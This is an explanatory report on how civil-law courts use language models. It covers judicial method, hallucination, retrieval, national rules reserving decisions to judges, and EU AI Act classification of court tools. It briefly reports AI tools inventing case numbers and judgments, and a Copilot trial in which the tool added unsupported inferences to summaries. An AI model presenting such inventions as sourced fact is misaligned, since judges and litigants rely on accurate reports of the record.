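# Using Language Models to Assist Judges in Civil Law Courts

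## How a civil law judgment is made and where language models are used

Courts in many countries now use language models, computer programs that generate text, to help judges and their staff prepare cases and write decisions. Much of this work happens in civil law systems, the legal tradition of most of continental Europe and Latin America. In these systems, enacted codes and statutes are the primary source of law, and earlier judgments usually do not formally bind later courts. (Lawyers also use "civil law" to mean the law of disputes between private parties, as opposed to criminal law.) Courts use the models to replace names in judgments before publication, sort and summarise case files, search statutes and case law, and draft text for the judge to correct. How much an error matters depends largely on which step of the judge's work it enters.

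### From provision to result

A judge in a code-based system starts by finding the provision that could give the claimant what he asks for. She splits its text into conditions, establishes what happened, and then decides whether the facts meet each condition. Lawyers call this last step subsumption. If the facts meet every condition, the legal consequence in the provision follows. Otherwise, the claim under that provision fails, and the judge considers any other provision that might support it.

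Article 1240 of the French *Code civil* shows the method well because it is a single sentence. It requires anyone whose fault causes damage to another person to repair that damage. The three conditions are a fault (*faute*), damage (*dommage*), and a causal link between them. The consequence is a duty to make good the loss, usually in money. Judgments from before the 2016 renumbering cite the same rule as article 1382.

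Suppose a walker crosses a farmer's field and leaves the gate open. During the night two sheep stray and drown in a canal, and the farmer sues the walker for €600. The two have no contract, so article 1240 is the natural basis for the claim. A neighbour testifies that she saw the walker go through the gate, past a sign asking people to shut it, and carry on. The judge finds the walker at fault because a reasonably careful person would have closed the gate. To show damage, the farmer produces an invoice for what he paid for the sheep. The causal link is harder to establish because the walker has a photograph of a hole in the fence and argues that the sheep left that way. The farmer has photographs of tracks running from the gate to the canal. The judge accepts the farmer's evidence, finds all three conditions met, and orders the walker to pay €600. If the tracks had started at the hole, the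 claim would have failed for lack of a causal link, despite the walker's fault and the farmer's loss.

Very little of this is mechanical. The article doesn't define fault, and the standard of the reasonably careful person comes from two centuries of court decisions. The steps also overlap, because a judge cannot tell which facts matter until she has a provision in mind, and a new fact can send her to a different provision. If the walker had bought a ticket to cross the field, for example, contract rules might apply instead. An early mistake can therefore affect later steps. If a summary of the file left out the photograph of the hole, the judge would not consider the causal question, and the finished judgment could still look flawless.

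### The judgment and the weight of earlier ones

The written judgment has three main parts. One sets out the facts and what each party asked for. Another sets out the reasons, which the judge must give the parties and which a court of appeal will examine. The operative part states what the court orders, for example that the walker must pay €600 and bear the costs. A French judgment ends with the operative part, after the words *par ces motifs* ("on these grounds"), while a German one puts it near the top, before the facts. The operative part is often just a few lines long, but enforcement officers act on it, so a wrong figure there does more immediate damage than a clumsy sentence in the reasons.

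Earlier judgments influence a new one mainly through its reasons. A French judge may not lay down general rules when she decides a case, and a previous ruling on open gates would not formally bind her, but she would still want to know about it. If the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil and criminal cases, has read "fault" in a certain way for decades, a judge who departs from that reading risks an appeal, so most judges follow settled case law unless they have a reason to break with it. Some decisions are binding, such as those of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, which all German courts and authorities must follow.

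In a common law system such as England's, the decisions of higher courts are a source of law and bind the courts below. An English judge faced with the drowned sheep would look for earlier cases on negligence, work out the rule that decided them, and ask whether the new case falls under it or differs in some way that matters. Judges in both systems routinely use statutes and case law, but the difference in the role of precedent affects what a research tool has to get right. A civil law court first needs the version of the provision that applied when the events took place, and then judgments that help interpret it.

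### How a language model produces text

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers train it on enormous quantities of text. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that came next. Further training makes the model follow instructions and answer questions. To generate text, the program computes the probabilities for the next token, picks one, adds it to the text so far and repeats the process. After "the court orders the defendant to", the word "pay" gets a high probability and "sing" gets one close to zero. The program produces summaries, translations and draft judgments in this same way, from different starting texts.

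The loop that generates text has no step that checks a register of judgments, which largely explains hallucination, meaning output that no source supports. A reference to a French judgment gives the court, chamber, date and case number in a fixed form, which a model trained on thousands of such references can reproduce perfectly. But unless the particular judgment left a strong trace in the model's parameters or its text is part of the input, the model produces a plausible date and number that may not belong to a real judgment. Common ways of training and grading models add to the problem because they sometimes reward guesses and often give no credit for admitting ignorance.

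The European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice (CEPEJ) advises courts on such matters. It is part of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union. Its *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025) describe two kinds of hallucination. Intrinsic hallucinations contradict the text given to the model, while extrinsic ones add false or impossible information. A summary in which the farmer admits to the hole in his fence, when his pleading denies it, would be intrinsic. An invented Cour de cassation ruling on open gates would be extrinsic. Lawyers have already submitted inventions of the second kind to courts. *Artificial intelligence in court*, from the German technology news site heise, reports that Berlin judges reprimanded the bar after receiving appeal submissions with fabricated case numbers and non-existent judgments.

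CEPEJ calls hallucinations inevitable, or at best something developers can mitigate, citing research from 2019 and 2024. Models have improved a great deal since then. The claim that errors can never be ruled out also does not establish how often they happen, which is what matters to a court deciding whether a tool saves work.

The usual way to reduce that frequency is retrieval-augmented generation, which runs a search before the model answers. Software first splits a document collection, such as the statutes in force or the file of one case, into passages and indexes them, often by converting each passage into a list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When a judge types a question, the software finds the passages closest to it and adds them to the model's input, along with the question and an instruction to answer from those passages. The model then continues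 a text that already contains article 1240, instead of relying on what its parameters retain from training.

This lets the court keep the tool current by replacing documents, without retraining the model, and gives the judge a passage she can open and compare with the answer. Cost is another reason to use it. The Consultative Council of European Judges (CCJE), another Council of Europe body, asked its members in early 2026 how their courts use AI. Germany replied that, because of the expense, almost none of the applications its federal states are developing involve training or fine-tuning a model (CCJE, *Compilation of responses to the questionnaire*, 2026). The states consider existing models' command of language adequate and use retrieval to supply the legal knowledge.

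Even with this method, the search may miss the decisive passage or return a repealed version of an article, and the model may misreport a passage that the search found correctly. A working link proves only that the document exists, so the judge has to read the document herself to check that it supports the sentence citing it.

### Four kinds of work

Most uses of language models in these courts fall under four tasks, and they sit at different distances from the decision.

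After a judgment is finished and before it is published, the court pseudonymises it by replacing names and other identifiers, so that readers could identify a person only with additional information. Courts often call this anonymisation, but in law that word means that nobody can reasonably identify the person at all. German courts use two tools for this. heise reports that "Aleks" is used in Lower Saxony and Bavaria, and "Jano" in Hesse and Baden-Württemberg, where it went into regular operation in the civil courts in December 2025. An error in pseudonymising can expose someone's private life, but it does not change the outcome of the case.

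Structuring and summarising the case file comes much earlier, while the judge is still working out what the parties disagree about. The case file holds the pleadings, evidence, records and orders of one case, and in a building dispute it can run to thousands of pages. A tool may put events in date order, extract names and sums, or place each of the defendant's replies beside the argument it answers. CEPEJ suggests that models could also identify the disputed issues by comparing the complaint with the response. In the sheep case, a model would show the judge that the parties agree about the dead animals but disagree about the hole in the fence.

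Searching the law means finding both the provision and the judgments that interpret it. In its answer in the CCJE compilation, France's Cour de cassation mentions plans for case-law research, analysis of the arguments in the parties' pleadings, and detection of legal questions that are new or common to several cases.

Drafting is the task closest to the decision itself, although much of it is routine. CEPEJ's *2nd Report on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Judiciary* (2026) includes Germany's StruKI project, which covers the processing of legal aid applications and the preparation of cost orders in mass proceedings. A Bulgarian tool in the same report goes further by generating draft judicial acts from binding case law and from decisions that appellate and cassation judges have selected. Preparing a cost order is close to arithmetic, but a full draft of the reasons contains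 a proposed subsumption, with a view on what "fault" means and which photograph to believe. The EU AI Act lists tools that help a judge apply the law to facts in this way as high-risk.

### Why courts want help

CEPEJ names the pressures that courts and justice ministries face: staff shortages, large volumes of mass claims, repetitive drafting, poor file management, delay, and difficulty in finding case law. Mass claims, which are large numbers of near-identical lawsuits over matters such as flight delays or diesel emissions, combine several of these pressures. The best-known example is the diesel litigation at the Higher Regional Court in Stuttgart, which had more than 13,000 such cases pending in October 2022, with complaints that often ran to over 100 pages. These figures come from the entry on OLGA, the court's software for sorting such cases by their facts, in the Greek Ministry of Justice's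 *ΕΦΑΡΜΟΓΕΣ ΤΝ ΣΤΑ ΔΙΚΑΣΤΙΚΑ ΣΥΣΤΗΜΑΤΑ ΚΑΤΑΓΕΓΡΑΜΜΕΝΕΣ ΑΠΟ ΤΟ ΚΕΝΤΡΟ ΠΟΡΩΝ ΚΥΒΕΡΝΟΔΙΚΑΙΟΣΥΝΗΣ* (2026), a copy of CEPEJ's catalogue of court technology. Most of the text in these complaints is the same from case to case, but the judge needs the few facts that differ, such as the engine, the date of purchase and the mileage, and someone has to find them in every file.

Officials measure backlogs by disposition time, which the European Commission's *2026 EU Justice Scoreboard* (2026) defines as the ratio of pending cases to cases resolved in a year. A court with 13,000 pending cases that resolves 6,500 a year has a disposition time of two years. The measure is useful for checking promises about efficiency, because a tool that halves drafting time will shorten disposition time only if judges use the saved hours to close more cases and new cases do not arrive faster.

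Filings may well arrive faster, since lawyers and litigants have language models too. According to the French answer to the CCJE, a great many lawyers' pleadings are obviously AI-written but do not disclose it. German judges complain of a flood of automated filings, but heise reports that the federal government has no figures to confirm an increase and that nobody collects them systematically.

### How widespread the tools are

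The best available count comes from CEPEJ's *Resource Centre on Cyberjustice and AI*, a public catalogue whose entries come mainly from officials responsible for digitalising their national courts. It held 125 tools in February 2025, according to CEPEJ's *1st Report on the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the judiciary* (2025), and 176 by the second report, which CEPEJ adopted in June 2026. Of the 176, 51 were added during 2025. CEPEJ classes 33 of those 51 as decision support and links the growth of this group to language models for legal research and drafting.

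| Category | All entries, 19 February 2026 (Greek Ministry of Justice) | Added in 2025 (CEPEJ) |
|---|---|---|
| Document search and review | 37 | 9 |
| Online dispute resolution | 10 | 3 |
| Prediction of litigation outcomes | 4 | 2 |
| Decision support | 70 | 33 |
| Anonymisation and pseudonymisation | 26 | 11 |
| Triage, allocation and workflow | 43 | 14 |
| Recording, transcription and translation | 17 | 5 |
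| Information and assistance services | 36 | 25 |

The columns add up to 243 and 102, well above the number of tools, because CEPEJ can file one tool under two categories. CEPEJ uses "decision support" for anything that facilitates or automates a stage of decision-making, including summarising texts and extracting information from applications. Most people would not think of a summariser as helping to decide a case. CEPEJ has received no report of a fully automated decision without human supervision.

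The total is only a rough guide to how many courts use language models. CEPEJ defines AI very broadly, does not check whether each tool meets the definition, and includes some electronic systems that plainly do not. The copy from the Greek Ministry of Justice lists an Australian program from 1995 that calculates how to divide a divorcing couple's assets, and German prison cameras meant to detect suicide attempts. Spain's justice ministry has five separate entries under document search for parts of a single suite, such as tools for finding dates and quantities, while similar tools in Germany may appear under different names in different states. Tools added in 2025 are not necessarily new, and they include a Ukrainian case-law database that dates from 2021.

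A CEPEJ survey from October 2025 measured the use of generative AI, which includes language models, more directly. It went to the same network of officials and had 33 respondents from the 43 member states addressed. Of the respondents, 46% confirmed that courts in their country use generative AI. Among those, 74% cited off-the-shelf products such as Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT or the translation service DeepL, and 52% customised tools, so at least a quarter cited both. The most common uses were summarising documents and other editorial help, and no respondent mentioned numerical estimates of case outcomes.

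The 46% figure does not fit 33 respondents, since fifteen yes answers would be 45% and sixteen would be 48%. The smallest base that fits all three published percentages is 50, with 23 yes answers. This might mean that some countries sent several replies, but CEPEJ does not explain the base. It seems safest to read the result as "somewhat under half". A yes could also mean anything from one pilot court to daily use across a whole judiciary.

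Several of the country answers of March 2026 point to the lower end of that range. Albania and Hungary told the CCJE that their courts use no AI, and France described only an experiment under its justice ministry. Such answers can depend on what counts as AI. The same Hungarian answer mentions a public database of court decisions that runs on AI-based search licences. CEPEJ warns of "shadow AI", the unauthorised use of commercial tools by people inside the courts. A survey of this kind would largely miss it, because officials can report only what they know about.

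CEPEJ found that countries have no systematic way of collecting data on the effects of AI in their courts, and that although AI reportedly makes legal work faster, there is so far no evidence that it makes justice fairer or decisions more accurate. Its thematic report on the impact of digitalisation and AI on judicial systems is due in 2027.

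## Which parts of judging may not be delegated

Before a court chooses a tool, it has to decide which acts only the judge may perform. CEPEJ's *Which part of judicial activity must remain irreducibly human?* (2026) came out of a discussion led by officials from Spain, France, Croatia and Estonia in June 2026. The officials preferred the question in the title to asking how far courts can automate. The national rules and European guidance on the subject all reserve the ruling for a human. They differ much more on the preparatory work, which is what courts want language models for.

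### The German reading of the constitution

The most detailed analysis comes from the presidents of Germany's higher regional courts, the Präsidentinnen und Präsidenten der Oberlandesgerichte (2026). They had a 55-person working group revise a 2022 paper to account for language models. The revised paper is not binding, but the presidents run many of the courts in which judges would use the tools.

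The presidents base their argument on article 92 of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, which entrusts judicial power to "den Richtern" (the judges). They take this to mean that natural persons must exercise the power and that it must remain a public task. An algorithm therefore cannot make the final decision in a judge's place, and a software company may not interfere with the core of judging. Ordinary statutes also support this reading. For instance, they require candidates for judgeships to have social competence and judges to swear to decide to the best of their knowledge and conscience.

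Article 101 also provides that nobody may be deprived of their lawful judge, the one whom general rules assign to the case in advance. A state that let a program give the ruling would breach this right too. Article 103 guarantees a hearing in court, which means that the parties may speak and learn what material the court has, and that the court must take their submissions into account. The presidents conclude that the procedure may not be fully automatic. Software that supports the decision is compatible with article 103 if the judge conducts the proceedings, above all the oral hearing, and alone has the power to decide.

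From article 92 they derive three zones:

- **The ruling** is the finding and pronouncement of what is lawful, and it belongs to the judge. In the case of the drowned sheep, this is the order to pay €600.
- **Clerical help**, such as extracting metadata from documents, does not touch judicial power at all. A program may copy the date and amount from the farmer's invoice into a form.
- **The grey zone** covers systems that prepare the decision. A program that compares the photographs of the tracks with the photograph of the hole, and reports which way the sheep probably went, has entered it.

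Within the grey zone, the presidents consider rule-based programs probably unproblematic because anyone can trace their logic in advance, although such programs cannot depart from the standard case their programmers had in mind. They are much warier of systems that learn from data. These systems combine very many variables and may keep optimising themselves, so even experts might be unable to explain a result. The presidents argue that someone who cannot survey the basis of a decision cannot take responsibility for it.

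That argument fits language models less well than it first appears. A court's model does not normally rewrite itself between cases, because its parameters stay the same until someone installs a new version. One of the presidents' own examples also counts against the argument. Suppose a model summarises a case about an assault at a park bench. The German word *Bank* means both a bench and a financial institution, and nobody can open the model and see how it arrived at the meaning "bench". A judge who prepares her judgment with that summary can still reach her decision transparently, as long as she can check the summary against the file, which does not require following the computation. Opacity becomes a serious objection when the output is an assessment she cannot check independently, such as a score for a witness's honesty.

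Article 97 protects judicial independence across the whole core of a judge's work, which includes scheduling, taking evidence, holding the hearing and writing the judgment as well as the ruling itself. The presidents see no problem with software doing formal or supporting work that an assistant would otherwise do. They are concerned about systems that make legal or factual assessments, produce forecasts or help to establish disputed facts, such as lie detectors and software that interprets facial expressions. They do not rule out transparent decision support with a sound scientific basis. Court administrations or outside firms may program it and choose its data, provided the judiciary keeps effective control.

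Much of this also applies to the *Rechtspfleger*, senior court officers whose duties include assessing costs and keeping the land register. A statute makes them independent in their decisions, although Article 92 does not cover them. So a court cannot assume that it may automate a task merely because no judge performs it.

### Pressure to use a tool

A ministry can influence judges without ordering them to follow a program. Suppose it bases staffing on three hours of a judge's time per flight-delay case, then introduces a drafting tool and cuts the figure to one hour. A judge who still writes her own reasons now falls two hours behind on every case, and her next appraisal will show that she closes fewer cases than her colleagues. The easiest way for her to keep up is to accept most drafts unchanged.

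For this reason the court presidents object to efficiency targets, staffing formulas and appraisal criteria that assume or favour the use of AI. They also object to a duty to use decision-support software, and to any pressure on judges to explain to the administration or to litigants why they did not use it or did not follow its result. Their objections carry some weight because court presidents in Germany write judges' appraisals.

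German constitutional law forbids every avoidable influence on how judges find the law, but an influence counts as avoidable only if the justice system can work without it. A ministry facing thousands of diesel cases could therefore argue that its courts need a sorting tool to cope. That argument is more plausible for software that puts files in order than for software that proposes results, since a court can clear a backlog without steering its judges towards a particular answer.

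### Rules in Italy and Spain

Italy has put the reservation into a statute, *Legge 23 settembre 2025, n. 132*. Under article 15, wherever courts use AI, "è sempre riservata al magistrato ogni decisione" (every decision is always reserved to the magistrate) on the interpretation and application of the law, the assessment of facts and evidence, and the adoption of measures. This covers every step of the method, including subsumption. But the article reserves only decisions, and it leaves the justice ministry to regulate the use of AI for organising court services, simplifying judicial work and handling ancillary administration. "Simplifying judicial work" could cover anything from a search box to a full draft. Article 7 takes a similar approach to medicine, allowing AI to support diagnosis and the choice of treatment but leaving the decision to the doctor.

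Il Sole 24 Ore's *Justice* covers new recommendations from the CSM, the Italian judiciary's governing council, after the justice ministry's trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot. The tool had filled gaps with inferences that the material did not support. When a tool adds such an inference to a summary, it in effect finds a fact, which article 15 reserves to the magistrate, even though the user asked only for a summary.

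Spanish law allows a judge to start from a machine-generated draft. Royal Decree-law 6/2023 permits fully automated acts only where they are simple and need no legal interpretation, such as numbering pages or issuing copies. Article 57 creates a separate category of "assisted" acts, in which the system generates a "borrador total o parcial" (full or partial draft) that may support a decision. The system may generate the draft only "a voluntad del usuario" (at the user's wish), the user must be free to change all of it, and it is not a decision until the competent person validates it.

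Spain's judicial council, the Consejo General del Poder Judicial, added rules for judges in January 2026 with its *Instrucción 2/2026, sobre la utilización de sistemas de inteligencia artificial*. The instruction requires "control humano real, consciente y efectivo" (real, conscious and effective human control). AI may not replace the judge in taking decisions, assessing facts or evidence, or interpreting and applying the law, and its results may not directly or indirectly constrain her freedom of judgment. Judges may use only systems that the justice administrations or the council provide. Within those limits, they may use AI to search for law, organise the file, and produce outlines, summaries and internal working drafts.

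The council allows working drafts on the condition that they do not decide anything or replace the "redacción personal" (personal drafting) of judicial decisions. But a separate point of the instruction lets judges use AI-generated drafts of the decisions themselves, if they come from an official tool. According to apd.cat's *The CGPJ opens proceedings against a judge who used ChatGPT*, judges may include such text in a ruling only after validating it critically, completely and personally. The two provisions are compatible if personal drafting means adopting a text as one's own, though the phrase more naturally means writing it. The council had a practical reason to allow such drafts, because several Spanish administrations were already developing tools to draft judgments, including one for the commercial courts.

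Morocco, whose procedural law owes much to France, recently adopted a stricter rule. *Le CSPJ encadre l'usage de l'intelligence artificielle par les juges* (La Nouvelle Tribune, 2026) reports that a circular from the country's judicial council confines AI to preparatory work and bars it as an aid to judicial decisions. The scope of the ban depends on where preparation ends. CEPEJ's catalogue classifies summarising software as "decision support", but a Moroccan judge might well regard the same software as preparation.

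### France's narrower prohibitions

French legislation is older and more specific. Article 47 of the data protection act of 6 January 1978 applies to any "décision de justice impliquant une appréciation sur le comportement d'une personne" (court decision involving an assessment of a person's conduct). Such a decision may not be based on any automated processing of personal data meant to evaluate aspects of that person's personality. For example, a court could not find the walker at fault because a program rated him careless from his past behaviour. A tool that summarises the evidence about the gate, or drafts reasons from it, does not evaluate anyone's personality, so the article does not apply to it.

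Article 47 is stricter for court decisions than a 2019 law is for private online mediation and arbitration services. The 2019 law forbids those services to rely *solely* on automated processing, but article 47 contains no such qualifier. A judge therefore cannot base a decision on a personality score, even if she adds reasoning of her own.

The same law of 2019 prohibits anyone from reusing the identity data of judges or registry staff to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict their actual or supposed professional practices. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a fine of €300,000. When the Conseil constitutionnel, France's constitutional court, upheld the ban the same year, it accepted parliament's concern that such profiling could lead to pressure on judges and to litigants choosing their court strategically. Critics object that the ban also hampers research into whether judges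 treat like cases alike.

The ban protects judges more clearly from outsiders than from their own administration. It covers the reuse of data from published judgments, but probably not a drafting tool's internal logs. An administration could use those logs to see how often each judge rejects a suggestion, and then exert the pressure that worries the German presidents. A court that wants to prevent this must itself restrict access to the logs.

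In September 2025, a joint advisory council on relations between judges and lawyers issued ethical guidance that covers drafting and research by French judges. The lawyer Vincent Fauchoux summarizes it by saying that generative AI "assists, but does not decide". Under the guidance, legal professionals should also be able to explain and justify the reasoning behind a decision. This is a more useful test than Fauchoux's summary because a colleague or a court of appeal can apply it.

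### The CEPEJ principles and the missing CCJE opinion

CEPEJ bases its December 2025 guidelines largely on the European Convention on Human Rights, whose article 6 guarantees a fair trial before an independent tribunal. The guidelines offer courts a common minimum standard where legislatures have not acted, but they are not legally binding. Three of their principles directly concern delegation.

"Jurisdictional power lies exclusively with judges." Courts should not delegate decision-making, legal reasoning or the assessment of evidence to generative AI, and may use it only for auxiliary or preparatory tasks. The judge remains solely responsible for the decision, whatever help she receives.

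The recommendations of an AI system "shall never be binding on judges", and nobody may require judges to use them. Judges should be able to opt out of receiving recommendations and need not specifically justify departing from one. CEPEJ also asks developers not to design systems to be persuasive, because a judge who feels free to disagree can still give way to a well-written text.

*Access to a human judge.* Courts should guarantee parties "meaningful access" to one and prohibit the total automation of judicial decisions.

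CEPEJ also names matters that courts should not entrust to AI at all, including cases that need a new interpretation of a norm and the review of laws against the constitution or international treaties. One reason it gives is that models lack the necessary understanding, an argument that becomes less convincing as models improve. The other is that constitutional review affects how citizens have chosen to govern themselves, a choice that would belong to humans even if a machine could make it well. A court that wants its list of reserved acts to last should base it on the second kind of reason, because otherwise it will have to reconsider the list with every new model.

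The CEPEJ guidelines are not fully consistent. They exclude AI from legal reasoning, yet the last stage of their proposed rollout allows a model to draft decisions in highly standardised procedures, incorporating the relevant case law. They give judges a right to opt out, but also recommend that judges should not have to activate the system themselves and that procedural law should determine its use in advance. A judge who does not want a draft may therefore have to refuse it, whereas under Spain's article 57 she receives one only if she asks.

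The Consultative Council of European Judges (CCJE) was due to take a position on AI in 2026. Its mandate page, *Opinion No. 29*, refers to AI in "judicial decision making", but the drafters widened this to the "judicial process", which includes preparatory work. At their April meeting in Porto, they settled on a structure drawn from existing Council of Europe and other standards (CCJE, 2026). They met again in Brussels in June to finalise the draft, which according to the CCJE (2026) weighs efficiency gains against safeguards for independence and also covers training. The plenary of 23–25 November 2026 was to examine and adopt it. By 5 December, no adopted text or announcement of a vote had been found, so courts cannot yet rely on the opinion.

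### Whether the last word is enough

Lawmakers and court leaders often reduce all this to the principle that the judge has the last word, a version of which appears in Recital 61 of the EU AI Act. Having the last word makes the judge responsible for the decision, but it does not mean she has made up her own mind.

In *Boletín Inteligencia Artificial*, a bulletin from a Spanish judges' association, Montalbán Losada, Piñeiro Vilas and Serrano (2026) discuss how assistance can turn into delegated judgment without anyone noticing. Piñeiro Vilas proposes to extend judicial independence to "cognitive independence", meaning a judge's ability to form a view of her own, which she may lack even when she is free from every outside order. The main risks of AI in the courts, according to Perich Sene and Sanchez Perez (2026) in *Inteligencia artificial, justicia y Estado de Derecho*, include "moral outsourcing"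 and the dilution of responsibility, where the judge signs the decision but treats the choice as the system's.

A finished draft can influence even a sceptical judge. The German court presidents distinguish automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output without adequate checking, from the default effect, the tendency to keep whatever is already there. Suppose a draft allows the farmer's claim, devotes a good paragraph to the tracks and mentions the hole in the fence in half a sentence. The judge has full legal power to allow or dismiss the claim, but she can sign the draft in a minute, whereas dismissing the claim would mean an afternoon of rewriting the reasons. Researchers can measure the size of this effect in experiments on over-reliance, but the rules on delegation are based on the assumption that judges will overcome it.

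The usual reply is that judges have worked from other people's drafts for generations. German trainee lawyers write draft judgments as part of their training. When a panel hears a case, one member often prepares a text for the others, and Italian courts employ staff in the *ufficio per il processo* who do similar work. Nobody concludes that the judges who sign these texts have given up their office. This practice shows that a judge need not write every sentence herself. It also fits the presidents' own test for article 97, which allows software to do what an assistant would have done.

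The long acceptance of clerks' drafts is much weaker as evidence that machine drafts are safe. It does not show that judges check clerks' drafts well, and those drafts may have the same default effect. Trainees also differ from models because a judge can ask a trainee why she left out the hole in the fence and she can describe what she was thinking, while a model's explanation of its own output is, as the presidents put it, a plausible reconstruction. One trainee's blind spot affects the files she handles, but a model used across a country can repeat the same mistake in thousands of cases, and the court of appeal may be using it too. The trainee also works under the judge's supervision, whereas a ministry or a vendor configures the model.

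Software does have some advantages over a trainee. It can link each statement in a draft to a page of the file, which few trainees do consistently, and a judge can discard its draft without offending anyone.

A draft that is waiting when the judge opens the file proposes a decision to her. If instead she first reads the pleadings, looks at the photographs and decides that the sheep got out through the gate, she can tell the tool to write up that result, and the draft carries out her decision. Spain's rule that the user must ask for a draft lets her decide first, which is safer, but article 57 does not require her to read the file before she asks.

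Even the safer order carries a risk, because judges sometimes discover while writing the reasons that a result they were sure of does not hold. A fluent draft from a tool can hide the flaw they would have found. This is the best argument for taking "redacción personal" literally. Leaving the writing to a tool does little harm in a routine flight-delay claim under settled case law, but it does much more when the case depends on a new reading of "fault", because working out the reasons is then most of the decision.

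## Classifying the tool under the EU AI Act and meeting its duties

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, allows courts to use language models but attaches duties to AI systems according to their purpose. The strictest duties short of a ban apply to high-risk systems, which normally include any tool that helps a judge interpret evidence or apply a statute. A tool that replaces names in a finished judgment is not high-risk, and many of the tools courts want fall between these two examples.

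The most detailed guidance on the borderline is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation on 19 May. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, predicts that supervisory authorities will still start from the guidelines and reports that the Commission promised a final version by the end of 2026. None had appeared by 5 December, so the Commission may still change any of the draft's examples.

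### Whether the Act's justice category covers the tool

Under the Act, an AI system infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, text or recommendations. Language models meet this definition, but plenty of court software does not. For example, EU law sets compensation for flight delays at €250, €400 or €600, mainly by distance. A program that takes the distance from a form and looks up the amount is not an AI system, because it only follows rules that people wrote. If the tool uses a language model to find the distance in the passenger's letter, the tool is an AI system.

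Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses of AI. Point 8(a) covers systems intended for a judicial authority, or for someone acting on its behalf, to assist it "in researching and interpreting facts and the law" and in applying that law to a concrete case. Courts are judicial authorities, but bodies that only manage them are not. An expert appointed by the court may act on its behalf, so an AI tool made for the expert's work can fall under point 8(a). Software made for a party's lawyer does not, because the lawyer acts for the party.

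The provider, roughly the body that develops the tool or has it developed, defines the intended purpose through its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. If a provider presents a general assistant as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission will treat those uses as part of the intended purpose. Forbidding judicial use in the terms of service does not help if the provider's brochure shows a judge drafting with the product.

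Point 8(a) joins its two kinds of assistance with "and", which could mean that a tool must do both. The European Commission reads them as alternatives, because help with either one is highly significant for the individual decision. That reading fits the way judges work, since a tool that misreports the evidence about the fence can change the result without mentioning article 1240. The literal reading is not absurd, but a provider who relies on it risks the Court of Justice later rejecting it.

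Recital 61, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, excludes purely ancillary administrative work from the high-risk category if it does not affect the administration of justice in individual cases. Its examples include pseudonymisation and communication between staff, to which the Commission adds transcription, the assignment of cases by workload and summaries for the press. Document retrieval is also generally excluded, but a tool is high-risk when it interprets the retrieved material, resolves an ambiguity or draws a legal conclusion.

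A tool that helps a judge reach a decision has a high-risk purpose, even if national law reserves every decision to her. The Commission states explicitly that a provider cannot make a system low-risk simply by requiring a human to approve the output.

### The article 6(3) exemption

Some tools fall under point 8(a) but do so little that the high-risk duties would be excessive. Article 6(3) exempts a system if it is intended for any one of the following:

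- (a) a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into fixed folders or finding duplicates;
- (b) improving the result of a completed human activity, such as proofreading a judge's draft;
- (c) detecting patterns in past decisions or departures from them, provided it does not replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review;
- (d) a preparatory task, such as indexing or linking documents before the assessment begins.

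The European Commission interprets all four grounds for exemption narrowly, since the exemption is meant for systems that do not materially influence the outcome. A preparatory tool may supply general information, such as the provisions that govern a type of case. Once it produces a recommendation or an evaluation of the specific case, it is no longer preparatory. The value of the dispute is irrelevant. A tool that drafts decisions in small claims, or payment orders for undisputed debts, gets no exemption because its output is so close to the decision.

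A tool that profiles people cannot use the exemption. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or behaviour. Extracting the neighbour's name from her witness statement is not profiling, but estimating her reliability from her past would be. A tool can also profile judges. Condition (c) covers software that flags departures from earlier rulings. By analogy with the Commission's example about recruiters, that software would lose the exemption if it also evaluated the personal characteristics of the judges who made those rulings.

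The provider decides for itself whether the exemption applies. It must write down its reasons before putting the system into service, and register the system in a public EU database. A supervisory authority can later disagree and demand full compliance, and can impose penalties if the provider misclassified the system to avoid the duties.

### A suite with five functions

Suppose a justice ministry plans a single program for its civil courts that searches statutes and case law by keyword, selects precedents by analysing the facts of the case, drafts reasons, checks a draft for unaddressed facts, and pseudonymises the judgment for publication. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, a web page with the draft's examples for this area, covers each function.

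| Function | Result if it stands alone | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | Outside point 8(a) | It works as a search engine and does not interpret anything |
| Selecting precedents from the facts | High-risk | It assists in interpreting the law or applying it to the case |
| Drafting reasons | High-risk | It assists with both the facts and the law |
| Checking a judge's draft for unaddressed facts | Exempt under article 6(3)(b) | It improves work that the judge has completed |
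| Pseudonymising the judgment | Outside point 8(a) | It is ancillary administration |

The check for unaddressed facts keeps its exemption only while it is limited to pointing out omissions. It may flag that the judge's draft never mentions the hole in the fence, but it must not assess whether the sheep went through the hole or how credible the walker is.

Two of the suite's five functions are high-risk under any interpretation, but the other three may also be regulated. When several components together materially influence an individual decision, the European Commission classifies them as one system, and an exemption for a single module no longer applies. Otherwise a vendor could avoid the duties by splitting a drafting tool into modules that each seem harmless.

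There is also a practical reason for this. In the sheep case, the search might return forty judgments on negligence. The selector picks three, all about open gates, and the drafting module uses them to write a page of fluent reasons for the judge to read. If the search missed a leading judgment on defective fences, that gap has shaped the draft, even though the search module only matched words. The search module's errors reach the decision through another component, and somebody has to test for them there.

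The suite changes the check even more, because condition (b) requires a completed human activity and the text being checked may come from the drafting module. In that case, one program reviews another's output before the judge has done any work of her own, and the check would probably not qualify for the exemption even without the rule on combinations.

Pseudonymisation can stay outside the high-risk system because it starts after the judge has signed and does not affect her decision. The Commission asks that such a component be genuinely separable and go into service independently, so the ministry would do well to install and document it as a separate product. The keyword search is harder to separate if its results feed the drafts. The ministry could offer a second, stand-alone search box, but the one inside the suite would remain part of the high-risk system.

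### Chronologies, summaries and search questions

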